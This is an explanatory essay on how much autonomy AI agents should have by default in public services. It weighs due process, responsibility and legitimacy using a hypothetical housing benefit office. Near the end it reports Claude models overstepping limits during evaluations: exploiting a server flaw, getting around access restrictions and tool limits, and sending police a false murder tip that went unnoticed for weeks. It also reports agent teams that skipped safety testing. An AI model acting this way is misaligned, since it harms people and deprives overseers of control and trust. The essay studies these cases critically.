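# Default levels of autonomy for AI systems in public-interest settings, and the role of human oversight

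## What does it mean to set a default level of autonomy?

An AI system's level of autonomy is how much it may decide and do before a person must act or approve. A default level applies unless someone justifies another. Public-interest settings are those where the work aims to benefit the public or people in need, such as welfare, health care, disaster relief and the courts. Governments, health services and charities increasingly use AI agents in these settings, so where to set the default has become a practical question. An AI agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases and email, without a person directing each step. It can advise an official, but it can also send a letter or stop a payment itself.

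Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) argue in *Whose Good, Whose Place?* that "the default should not be maximum agency, but accountable agency." Maximum agency, or maximal autonomy, means letting a system do everything it is technically able to do, with people at most watching. For accountable agency, they want a system's builders to state what they delegate to it, how they will detect failures, who is responsible when it does harm, and how the communities affected can contest what it does. As a rule for public bodies, this becomes an accountable default, meaning a starting level of autonomy at which a named body answers for each outcome and affected people can challenge it.

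### The survey behind the claim

The sentence comes at the end of a survey of research on agentic AI for social good. Nemkova and colleagues based their searches on the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which range from ending poverty to building strong public institutions. They found 177 candidate papers and kept 112, published between 2015 and 2026, mostly since 2023. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, read each title and abstract and labelled the paper on eight points, including how autonomous the proposed system was and whether anyone had tried it in practice. One of the three researchers then labelled 50 papers by hand without seeing the models' labels, and the hand labels took precedence over the models'.

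Only 28 of the 112 papers reported any real-world test. Of these, 23 reported small-scale tests, ranging from studies with recruited participants to small operational pilots, and five reported field deployments. Nearly all the other papers presented concepts or simulations. These counts come from abstracts, so they miss government pilots that never became academic papers and trials that the abstracts don't mention. Even so, researchers have proposed agents for public work far more often than they have tried them.

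The labels for autonomy were the hardest to apply consistently. The models had to choose between "advisory", "decision-support", "mixed", "fully autonomous" and "not applicable", and they chose the same label for 68% of the candidate papers. Two coders will agree on some papers by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about 28% of the papers, so kappa was 0.56, a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. A version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was higher, at 0.73, which suggests that many of the disagreements were between neighbouring labels.

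Nemkova and colleagues interpret the low figure as evidence that papers in the field are vague about where the system's authority stops and a person's begins. The brevity of abstracts may explain part of it. A quirk of the two models probably doesn't explain it all, since the human coder agreed with them on autonomy only 68% and 74% of the time, though the sample deliberately included hard cases. If the papers are vague, many of these proposals leave the level of autonomy unstated, so nobody can justify it.

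A related gap is that none of the 47 papers the researchers grouped under institutional and social policy named a specific country, city or population in its title or abstract. Accountability is hard to assess for a system that isn't tied to a specific place, because there is no agency responsible for it and no appeals body to hear complaints.

The survey is good evidence that work in this field has been tested little and described imprecisely. Nemkova and colleagues state that they did not measure social impact, so the survey is not evidence that accountable agents do more good than unrestricted ones. Their statement about the default is a recommendation that needs separate supporting arguments.

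### A benefit office

In a hypothetical example, a city agency pays housing benefit to low-income tenants and uses an AI agent to handle their annual renewals. The agent gathers documents (payslips, the lease, records from other departments) and checks them against the rules. It can then renew, reduce or stop the payment, or flag the case as suspected fraud. Caseworkers use the agent, but its actions affect the tenants.

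Even in a job this small, "autonomy" covers actions with very different consequences. If the agent fetches the wrong payslip, somebody has to fetch another, but if it wrongly stops a payment, a tenant may miss the rent.

### Scales of autonomy

A widely used ten-level scale of automation originates in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles. At level one, the person does everything. The computer offers options at level two, narrows them down at level three and recommends one at level four. At level five it acts if the person approves, and at level six it acts unless the person vetoes within a set time. At level seven it acts first and always reports afterwards, at level eight it reports only on request, and at level nine it reports only if it judges a report necessary. At level ten it acts and ignores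 the person.

A single ladder assigns one level of autonomy to a whole job, which is awkward for the benefit office. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level. The city could let its agent collect every document unprompted and calculate every entitlement, but leave the decision to cut a payment to a caseworker. They also warned that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace them. In the benefit office, a caseworker who used to assess claims might now check the agent's assessments.

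Several newer scales deal specifically with AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sorts these scales by whether they grade how much of the task the agent performs, what role the agent plays, or what role remains for the user. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades how much of the task the agent performs, using six levels adapted from the scale for self-driving cars. It also notes that the field has no standard way to classify autonomy.

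*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a designer intends an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it distinguishes five roles for the user. To show how the roles differ, it changes only the role and keeps the agent, its tools, its computer and the user's request the same. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

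As an *operator*, the user runs the work. The user plans the research and opens the browser, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves the action. Feng and colleagues think this level suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, where a wrong action has serious consequences.

A *collaborator* shares the work. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two divide the tasks. For example, the agent might read reports while the user analyses the data. The user can rewrite anything the agent produces and take over any task at any time. The design therefore has to allow handovers in both directions and show both the user and the agent the state of the work.

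A user acting as a *consultant* may have no way to take over the research. The agent plans and carries out most of it, and asks the user for expertise and preferences, such as which literature to pursue or whether a reference looks reliable. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but the agent makes them.

An *approver* hears from the agent only when the agent is stuck, needs something like a password, or reaches an action that requires sign-off. An agent would ask a consultant what a final report should look like, but it would pick a format itself and ask an approver to confirm it. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for work with many low-stakes decisions. They also warn that a disengaged user may approve things without reading them.

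An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues write that the risks of this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions, such as a closed environment from which the agent's actions cannot reach the outside world, or a task on which someone can show that human intervention makes the result worse.

Their central argument is that a designer can choose the level separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can have instructions to consult its user before each step, and a modest one can run unattended on a narrow, simple job. Capability still has some influence, as they accept. But if autonomy simply followed from capability there would be nothing for a default to decide, because each improvement in the model would settle the matter. On their account "the system can do this" is one consideration among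 several, and somebody still has to choose. (They would have an outside body certify the highest level at which a given agent may run.)

The level of autonomy is also separate from the size of the consequences. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's causal impact on a separate scale, and contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions. In the benefit office, an agent that corrects postcodes unattended has the same level of autonomy as one that ends tenancy support unattended, but the consequences are much smaller, so a single number cannot describe both autonomy and impact.

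### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents mostly use a shorter vocabulary, in which the "loop" is the cycle from the system's output to an action in the world. The OECD (2022), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, included this vocabulary in a framework for classifying AI systems and defined four positions. The right-hand column applies them to a cut in a tenant's benefit at the invented office.

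| Position of the person | Rule | A cut in benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Human support | The system cannot act on its own output | The agent suggests a figure, and the caseworker uses it or ignores it |
| Human in the loop | The system acts if a person agrees | The agent prepares the cut, which takes effect once a caseworker approves |
| Human on the loop | The system acts unless a person vetoes | The cut takes effect on Friday unless a caseworker blocks it |
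| Human out of the loop | The system acts without human involvement | The cut takes effect at once |

The two middle rows differ in what happens when the caseworker does nothing, perhaps because she is ill or has four hundred files waiting. The tenant's payment stays the same if the system has a human in the loop, but is cut if it has a human on the loop. Feng and colleagues have no separate level for a veto over a single pending action, although the distinction between approval and veto may be the most important one on the scale for a busy office.

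More human involvement does not always protect the tenant. Suppose the agent finds that a tenant still qualifies, but the payment will lapse unless someone renews it. If a human in the loop must approve the renewal, the tenant loses the payment when nobody reads the file. The same rule that guards against a wrongful cut can cause a wrongful interruption, so it makes much more sense to set a level of autonomy for a particular action than for the system as a whole.

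### The person the scales leave out

These scales define autonomy only in relation to the person who runs or directs the system. For Feng and colleagues, the user is whoever issues the initial request, which may even be another AI agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the term "principal" for the person or group that directs the agent. For the OECD, the human in the loop is the person who can approve or veto. In the benefit office, all of these roles belong to the caseworker or her managers. The tenant did not issue the request, does not see an activity log and cannot turn the system off.

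When somebody asks an agent to book their own holiday, the user is also the person affected, so a scale of user roles captures most of what matters. In welfare, they are nearly always different people. Elsewhere in its framework, the OECD separates users from "impacted stakeholders", who need not interact with the system at all. Its example is credit scoring, where the bank's employees use the score and consumers are affected by the result.

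Changing the level of autonomy in the benefit office therefore redistributes power among the agency's staff and its software. If the city moves its caseworkers from observers to approvers, they gain a say over each cut. A tenant gains only when a caseworker notices an error and acts on it. We need evidence to know how often reviewers do that, because a scale of autonomy doesn't measure it.

### A default is a presumption

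A default level of autonomy works like the presumption of innocence, under which many criminal courts treat the accused as innocent until the prosecution proves guilt. The presumption determines who has to make the case and what the court does if the case is weak. It does not imply that most defendants are innocent, and it does not prevent conviction.

Suppose the city wants its agent to stop payments without anyone's approval. If the default is maximal autonomy, the agent may start immediately, and a tenants' group that objects must show that the arrangement does harm. If the default is accountable autonomy, the city must first show why unattended stoppages are justified, who will answer for them and how a tenant can get one undone. When strong evidence shows that an agent works well or fails, both defaults lead to the same decision. They lead to different decisions when the evidence is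 thin or contested, or when nobody has looked. Much of the academic work on such agents is in that position, with five field deployments in 112 papers, so the default alone would decide many cases.

Few people argue that AI systems should have maximal autonomy without conditions. The serious alternative to an accountable default is to give each decision to the human or the machine, whichever performs better. This rule is also a default, and it also has to specify who decides when nobody has measured the difference in performance.

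A ban differs from a default because no justification can override it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and three co-authors, argues for a ban. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come close to the same conclusion, but they hold that full autonomy is not a desirable goal unless the system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are both reliably aligned with human purposes and tightly limited. Because their position allows exceptions, it is a default, even though the conditions are severe. A ban and a default can also be used together, since a ban on the highest level of autonomy leaves open which lower level a system should start at.

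The city must also decide how heavy to make the burden. It might accept a written rationale from the agency, or insist on a trial with results. The requirement is effectively a ban if no evidence could meet it, and has no effect if any form letter would. Nemkova and colleagues put the burden on the people who propose a system. Their short reporting standard for research papers asks these people to explain why the system needs to be an agent at all and why it needs the autonomy they give it. Some laws already place a similar burden on organisations that make automated decisions about people.

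If an agency sets no default, the software's installed settings become the default. The supplier who chose those settings had no particular reason to think about this city's tenants.

### Autonomy and contestability are separate

The second component of accountable agency is contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it changed. No autonomy scale measures it. The OECD lists "action autonomy" and "optionality and redress" as separate criteria, in different parts of its framework. Under redress, it distinguishes three kinds of system: those whose output users cannot opt out of, those whose output they can opt out of, and those whose output they can challenge or correct, or reverse afterwards. The OECD's definition of this criterion covers both users and affected people, but the list mentions only users. This omission matters because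 a bank employee who can override a credit score has a form of redress that may do nothing for the applicant.

Whether a human is involved in a decision is separate from whether people can challenge it. A benefit office can allow or refuse challenges to its decisions, whether or not a human is involved in making them.

In the first case, a caseworker has read and signed a cut. The tenant receives a letter that gives the lower figure but no reasons and no one's name. The time limit for appeals started on the day of the decision, two weeks before the letter arrived. The caseworker may have been careful, but the tenant has no way to tell her if she was wrong. This case combines low autonomy with low contestability.

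Now suppose the same caseworker signs the same cut, but the letter shows the income figure she used, names the office responsible and explains how to object. The old payment continues until someone has heard the objection. The agent has no more autonomy than before, but the tenant can now check the figure and contest the cut before it takes effect.

Automatic decisions also differ in how easily people can contest them. The agent might reduce a tenant's payment without anyone's approval and send the tenant a message that day with the figure it relied on. The tenant replies that the payslip belongs to a son who has moved out, the old payment resumes at once, and a caseworker looks at the file within the week. Here the agent has high autonomy, and the tenant can easily contest its decision. For a simple factual error, this may serve the tenant better than the signed letter with no reasons.

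Critics of automated welfare worry about the remaining combination. The agent flags a case as fraud overnight and stops the payment. The tenant finds out when the rent fails to go through, and the person who answers the phone can see the flag but cannot explain or lift it.

These offices are hypothetical, and the contrasts between them would be less clear in practice. Autonomy can also add to the work of keeping decisions contestable, because an agent that processes a year's renewals in an afternoon can produce more objections than a small appeals team can hear. But the cases show that a position on one dimension does not determine a position on the other, and that "accountable agency" does not correspond to a single level on any scale of autonomy. A city that adopted it would have to name the body that answers for each outcome and give tenants a working way to object. It would still have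 to decide separately for renewals, cuts, stoppages and fraud flags whether a caseworker must sign first.

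## Why start from limited autonomy that people can challenge?

Five arguments support an accountable default. They appeal to due process, individual justice, responsibility, legitimacy, and the scale of automated mistakes. Only the argument from individual justice directly supports having a person make the decision, and only in a limited class of cases. The others mostly support a right to challenge the decision whoever made it, an institution that must answer for it, or limits on how far a mistake can spread before anyone notices.

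### Due process

A government that wants to take something from a person generally has to tell them, give reasons and listen to their reply. Lawyers in the United States call this due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged how the city ended their welfare payments. The Supreme Court held that the city had to offer a hearing before it stopped the payments, because an eligible person would otherwise have nothing to live on during the dispute. The Court also required an impartial decision-maker, who had to state reasons and point to the evidence.

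The law professor Danielle Citron applied this principle to software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She starts from the premise that the state owes people notice, reasons and a hearing when it takes a benefit away. People can use those rights only if they can find out which rule the state applied to which facts, and an automated system can end a benefit without recording either. A state that automates these decisions must therefore build the record, the notice and the hearing into the system.

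Citron's examples include Colorado's benefits system. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers translating state and federal rules into code introduced more than 900 incorrect rules. One of them caused the system to deny public health insurance to breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. A patient who received a notice of ineligibility could not tell that the code was wrong, and her caseworker probably couldn't either. Citron recommended audit trails that record the rules behind each decision. She also wanted the officials who hear appeals to explain in writing how far they relied on the computer's output.

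The best objection is that safeguards cost money. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing. It told courts to weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to go wrong and how much an extra safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government. If an automated system rarely makes mistakes, an extra safeguard prevents few of them, and spending on hearings leaves the agency less money to help people pay rent.

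One reply is that the agency often doesn't know the error rate, and appeals are one way to find out. Another is that automated decisions share code, so one appeal can reveal an error that affects many people. Suppose a tenant disputes a $300 cut, and the hearing, which costs the city $500, uncovers a faulty rule that has cut the payments of 2,000 other tenants by the same amount. The hearing costs more than the amount in dispute, but it exposes another $600,000 of wrongful cuts. A hearing about one caseworker's mistake would rarely reveal so much. The agency gets this benefit only if its appeals staff look for the cause of an error as well as correcting the individual file.

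Due process therefore strongly supports a right to challenge decisions and, for payments that people live on, continuing the payments until someone has heard the challenge. It has much less bearing on who should make the original decision. The Court's reasoning in *Goldberg* would have been the same if a computer had prepared every termination notice. The law professor Aziz Huq goes further and rejects a general right to a human decision.

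### Individual justice

Suppose a tenant's employer underpaid her for months and then made up the difference in one lump sum. The benefit agent reads one very large payslip, applies the income limit as written and cuts her benefit. The code contains no mistake, and a letter with full reasons would accurately describe what the agent did, but the rule doesn't suit her case.

The argument from individual justice is that a public body should judge each person on the merits of their own case. Any general rule will misjudge some people, and a decision-maker can find them only by looking beyond the rule. So a rule alone should not settle anyone's case, however accurate it is on average.

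In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), the computer scientist Reuben Binns argues that only human judgment can provide individual justice, which he takes to mean assessing a case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. A machine-learning system can't do this, on his account, because it works by generalising from earlier cases.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) proposes a more modest version, in which a decision-maker should not presume that a rule suits the person it is about to affect. Before applying the rule, the decision-maker must check that this person isn't an exception, with more care when the possible harm is greater. A cursory look is enough when little is at stake. When the risk of harm is high, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception and inflict the harm only when sufficiently confident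 that she isn't. This works like a default for the individual case, without requiring the person to prove that she is an exception.

Their point applies even to a highly accurate system, because accuracy is an average. A system that is right about 98% of tenants may be wrong about this one, and her caseworker cannot tell from that figure. Cen and Raghavan also argue that exceptions are hard to predict. Some people are exceptions because the training data contained few people like them, and others because the model is too simple to capture their situation, or because the agency uses it in a different place from where its developers trained it. The relevant fact can also be missing from the data, as it is for the tenant with the lump sum. Her payslip shows the amount but not the reason for it, so the agent cannot distinguish her from a tenant who got a large pay rise.

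Critics reply that officials who are free to make exceptions can make them unfairly. A caseworker who notices that one tenant's lump sum was back pay may not bother to ask the next tenant about theirs. American legislators adopted mandatory minimum sentences partly to make sentencing more predictable and consistent. Binns recognises that individual justice is in tension with treating like cases alike. A rule that gives the wrong result for a few people may still be fairer overall than decisions swayed by officials' moods or prejudices.

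The objection is strongest where the stakes are modest and there are many similar cases, and weaker where a mistake would be grave. Cen and Raghavan point to *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the offence. Legislators could keep mandatory minimums for other crimes. A benefit office could also limit the unfairness by letting caseworkers use their discretion only to spare a tenant a cut, never to impose one. Some tenants would still get a more sympathetic caseworker than others, but nobody would lose a benefit because of it.

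If Binns is right, this argument supports a human decision wherever individual justice matters. The weaker version supports a human decision only where the harm would be serious and the decisive fact may be missing from the records. Even then, the city could have the agent refer uncertain cases to a caseworker, or bring in the caseworker when the tenant objects. Waiting for an objection is riskier, because a tenant who is ill or can't read the letter may never make one. For a routine renewal in the tenant's favour, individual justice gives little reason to require a person's signature.

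### Responsibility

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could have known how it would behave. A learning machine acts on rules that nobody wrote and that may change while it operates. Sometimes neither its maker nor its operator has enough control over it, so nobody can fairly be blamed for what it does. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

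The case for a default also assumes that public bodies should not expose people to harm that nobody can answer for. If Matthias is right about learning machines, a public body should limit an AI agent's autonomy enough that someone can still answer for the results.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If the city wants to cut benefits only for tenants whose income has risen, an agent that treats a missing payslip as proof of higher income fails this condition. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them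 responsible for its effects.

Requiring a person to sign every decision satisfies neither condition. Our caseworker might approve four hundred files in a day, including a wrongful cut caused by a fault in the agent. If the city investigated, it would find her name on the file, even though she didn't know how the agent worked and had no time to check its figures.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made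 serious errors, but they had to take over suddenly, in confusing conditions, from automation that had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

Some legal scholars would deny that there is a gap to worry about. Employers already pay for harm their employees cause, and manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, even when no manager foresaw the accident. A legislature could similarly make the city liable for whatever its benefit agent does. The tenant could then sue the city even if no individual deserved the blame.

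This is a good objection to the claim that autonomous systems make responsibility impossible. But it depends on the law naming the responsible body beforehand, so it supports the accountable default. If the law doesn't name one, the city can blame the agent's supplier, the supplier can blame the developer of the underlying model, and the developer can blame the city's instructions. Liability is also only part of answering for harm. A city that pays every claim from an insurance fund but never learns why the agent went wrong will go on harming tenants. The city also needs records that let it find the cause and an official with the authority to switch the agent off.

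The argument from responsibility therefore supports making the institution answerable. It supports requiring a caseworker's approval only if she has the time, knowledge and authority to make a difference. Otherwise, her approval may leave the tenant no safer while giving the city someone to blame.

### Legitimacy

To justify its power over people, a public body needs authority as well as good results. In a democracy, that authority comes from law and from processes that citizens can influence. A legislature that authorised officials to decide on housing benefit did not necessarily authorise them to hand the decision to an AI agent. This lack of authority can arise unintentionally, as in Citron's Colorado example, where programmers in effect made policy by coding limits that no law contained. Nobody had voted for those limits or had a chance to comment on them.

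People who depend on public services also have little power to object by leaving. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, distinguishes two responses to an organisation that is getting worse: leaving it ("exit") and complaining to try to change it ("voice"). A customer who dislikes a bank's chatbot can switch banks, but a tenant cannot take her claim to a different housing benefit office, so her continued use of the service does not show that she accepts how it works. The argument is that because she cannot leave, she needs an effective way to complain, and the city needs explicit authority for what it has delegated.

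In *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, the political theorist Ziyaad Bhorat broadens this thought into a qualified right with three parts: a right to work, a right to know where the things we consume come from, and a right to make our own decisions. When decisions are automated, he wants people to "sit at the apex of decisions that materially affect them" and to have channels for challenging the technology. He mentions, as one possible channel, British proposals for an ombudsman to hear complaints about automated decisions in areas from credit scoring to health care. Bhorat accepts that automation can improve a service such as driving licence renewal. He worries more about public goods and about poorer or less connected communities, who have less access to technology and are less able to bear the losses when it fails.

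Bhorat also argues that people become good citizens partly by practising deliberation, so a society that automates moral and political decisions will lose some of its ability to make them. That may be true of juries and town councils, but it is less plausible for benefit renewals, where the caseworker, not the tenant, practises deliberation.

A sceptic could object that nobody elects caseworkers either. Their authority comes from the law, and a legislature could give the same authority to an automated system after a public debate. Insisting on human decisions in the name of democracy would then override a democratic choice. I have no good reply to this as an objection to requiring human decisions. But the legislature's approval must still be specific and informed, and it must leave people who depend on the system a way to complain. A general power to "administer" a benefit, which legislators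 granted when people did all the administering, is weak authority for an agent that stops payments overnight.

In November 2026, AI company leaders had a related argument about systems far more powerful than a benefit agent. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported in Axios on a debate over whether humans should willingly step aside for AI. Some people inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reportedly thought that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decision-making. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) described warnings from Meta's Alexandr Wang against a "handover" of society and from OpenAI's Sam Altman against losing "agency and control".

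Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), he opposes handing governance over to AI but thinks that giving it more agency in tasks like driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives.

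These are public statements by business rivals, and we can't infer from them how any of the companies would behave. But Amodei's distinction is useful, though difficult to apply to the benefit office. Stopping a payment is one of thousands of tasks for the agency, but it is also an exercise of state power over the tenant. One way to draw the line is to ask whether the output binds someone who did not ask for it and cannot refuse it. A drug designed by an AI system must pass trials and regulatory review before it reaches a patient, whereas a stopped payment affects the tenant directly. By this test, much routine administration counts as governing, so it needs an authorised institution and a way to object in order to be legitimate.

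### Scale and irreversibility

A faulty AI agent can make the same mistake in every file in a city, whereas a careless caseworker can harm only the tenants whose files she handles. The argument from scale also relies on two other facts: an agency may take a long time to notice a mistake, and some of the harm is permanent. A tenant who loses her home in March does not get it back when the city repays her benefit in June. Until an agency has good evidence about a system, it should therefore limit what the system can do before someone would detect and stop an error.

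Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that a single arbitrary decision need not wrong the person it misjudges. If one employer rejects an applicant for a silly reason, another may hire her. But if every employer uses the same algorithm, that reason can shut her out of a whole field of work. Cen and Raghavan similarly compare algorithms with human decision-makers, who also err but in more varied ways. In public services, one agency may be the only provider, so an error in a single system can leave people with no alternative. Australia's Robodebt scheme used one faulty method of averaging income to raise debts against hundreds of thousands of people.

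Autonomy adds to the problem because errors can build on one another. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* divides systems into five levels by how much of a program's course the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses between paths, then selects tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code. A wrong answer at a low level may mislead a reader, but in a system that takes many steps, later steps can build on it. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, it will complete a twenty-step job without error only about two-thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

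Mitchell and her co-authors conclude that risks to people rise as users cede more control. They judged how values such as accuracy, privacy and safety would fare at each level of autonomy, using research, product claims, industry surveys and news reports. Their conclusion is therefore a reasoned judgment rather than a measured accident rate. They accept that some benefits grow with autonomy, since a system that needs less guidance can help people more. They favour semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, as the better balance of risk and benefit.

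#### How long a mistake can go unnoticed

An episode from 2026 shows how slow even an AI developer may be to detect what its own system has done. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had done things on real websites that they should not have done. In some cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also submitted a sensitive form and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said most of these cases were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task.

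On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had the model inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it reached a police page with a tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

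Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. The police then found that their system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. They called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

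Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact, and the false tip seems to fit that description. Because the episode happened in a test, it doesn't show how often agents in public services misbehave, but it is better evidence of how hard misbehavior is to detect. The developer had complete logs, yet the action went unnoticed for ten weeks. The police had the tip in their records but no reason to suspect that a machine had invented it. A family whose case it concerned would have had even less chance of finding out, so a right to challenge would not have helped them.

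The length of the delay matters because harm accumulates. Suppose the city's agent processes 500 renewals a day and wrongly cuts off benefits in 1% of them. If nobody notices for 72 days, 360 tenants will have lost their benefits. A better model could reduce that number by making the agent more accurate. Even without one, the city can reduce it by letting the agent handle fewer cases at first or by finding errors sooner.

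#### When every agent leaves the problem to another

Dividing work among several agents can make errors harder to catch. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one experiment, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the software on another 100 records, 28 of them for patients with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The researchers told the agents that a missed case would be fatal.

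The researchers gave the agents the goals of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis. Even if the software treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the safety goal and the cost goal.

Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, and each programmer wrote one part of the software. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the teams' software missed roughly 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two of the other models, and only 5 points and 1 point for the last two. A model that behaves well alone may therefore behave much worse in a team, and an agency could not predict the difference from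 tests on a single agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others in a group. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to attempt a fix when they did. Single agents scored 24 points higher on safety on average across the models, but the difference fell to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes. They used another Claude model to identify these behaviours from the logs, and it had access to the outcome of each run, which may have biased its judgments. In a second experiment, on recommending news articles, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

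Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it. The researchers tested only Claude models in artificial tasks, and the agent in charge was itself software, so the results are no evidence that a human supervisor would do better. But they suggest that checking a job step by step can miss a danger that appears only when the steps are combined. A caseworker who approved the benefit agent's work one step at a time might miss such a danger too.

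#### Whether scale also makes mistakes easier to fix

Defenders of automation can respond that scale also makes errors easier to find and correct. If a hundred caseworkers misunderstand a rule in different ways, the city must find and retrain each of them, but it can correct an agent once for all future decisions. A repeated error also leaves a pattern, which an auditor may find more easily than scattered human mistakes.

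Both points are right, but they apply only after someone has looked for the pattern and found it. They give the city a reason to invest in monitoring and appeals before it expands the agent's authority, and they show that the argument from scale does not require a person to approve every decision. The city could let the agent handle a few hundred renewals, compare a sample with careful human decisions, and then raise the limit. It could have the agent stop automatically if the share of cuts rises suddenly. It could also require approval before actions that nobody can undo, such as ending support when an eviction is imminent, if the reviewer is likely to catch the mistakes.

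The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to limit actions that could do lasting damage, but not to slow down an agent that only keeps payments going. A tenant can also lose her home because a renewal waited too long for a signature.

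## When is more autonomy the better starting point?

The main alternative to an accountable default is to give each decision to whichever performs better, a human or a machine. Supporters of this rule expect it to shift a good deal of public work from people to machines, and some want the law to require that shift.

### A right to automation

The law professor Orly Lobel argues in *Automation Rights* (2024) that high stakes are a reason to use a machine if it makes fewer mistakes than a person. Legislators usually respond to high stakes by requiring a human in the loop, which she thinks is backwards. She proposes a right to demand AI where it outperforms people, and a duty to deploy it. In some circumstances, she would have the law prohibit human intervention.

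Lobel also argues that critics of AI apply a double standard, judging a system's failures in absolute terms and seldom asking how often officials fail at the same job. She partly blames biases such as a preference for existing arrangements and a tendency to overrate our own performance. She proposes comparing machines with people on six axes, which the right-hand column applies to the invented benefit office.

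| What to compare | The question for the benefit office |
|---|---|
| Performance (accuracy, consistency, safety, speed) | Who gets more renewals right, and how long do tenants wait? |
| Scale and access | Who can reach tenants who never apply? |
| Opacity | Is the agent's figure harder to explain than a caseworker's judgment? |
| Tracing failures | Whose mistakes leave a record that an auditor can find? |
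| Learning | Is it easier to correct the software or to retrain the staff? |
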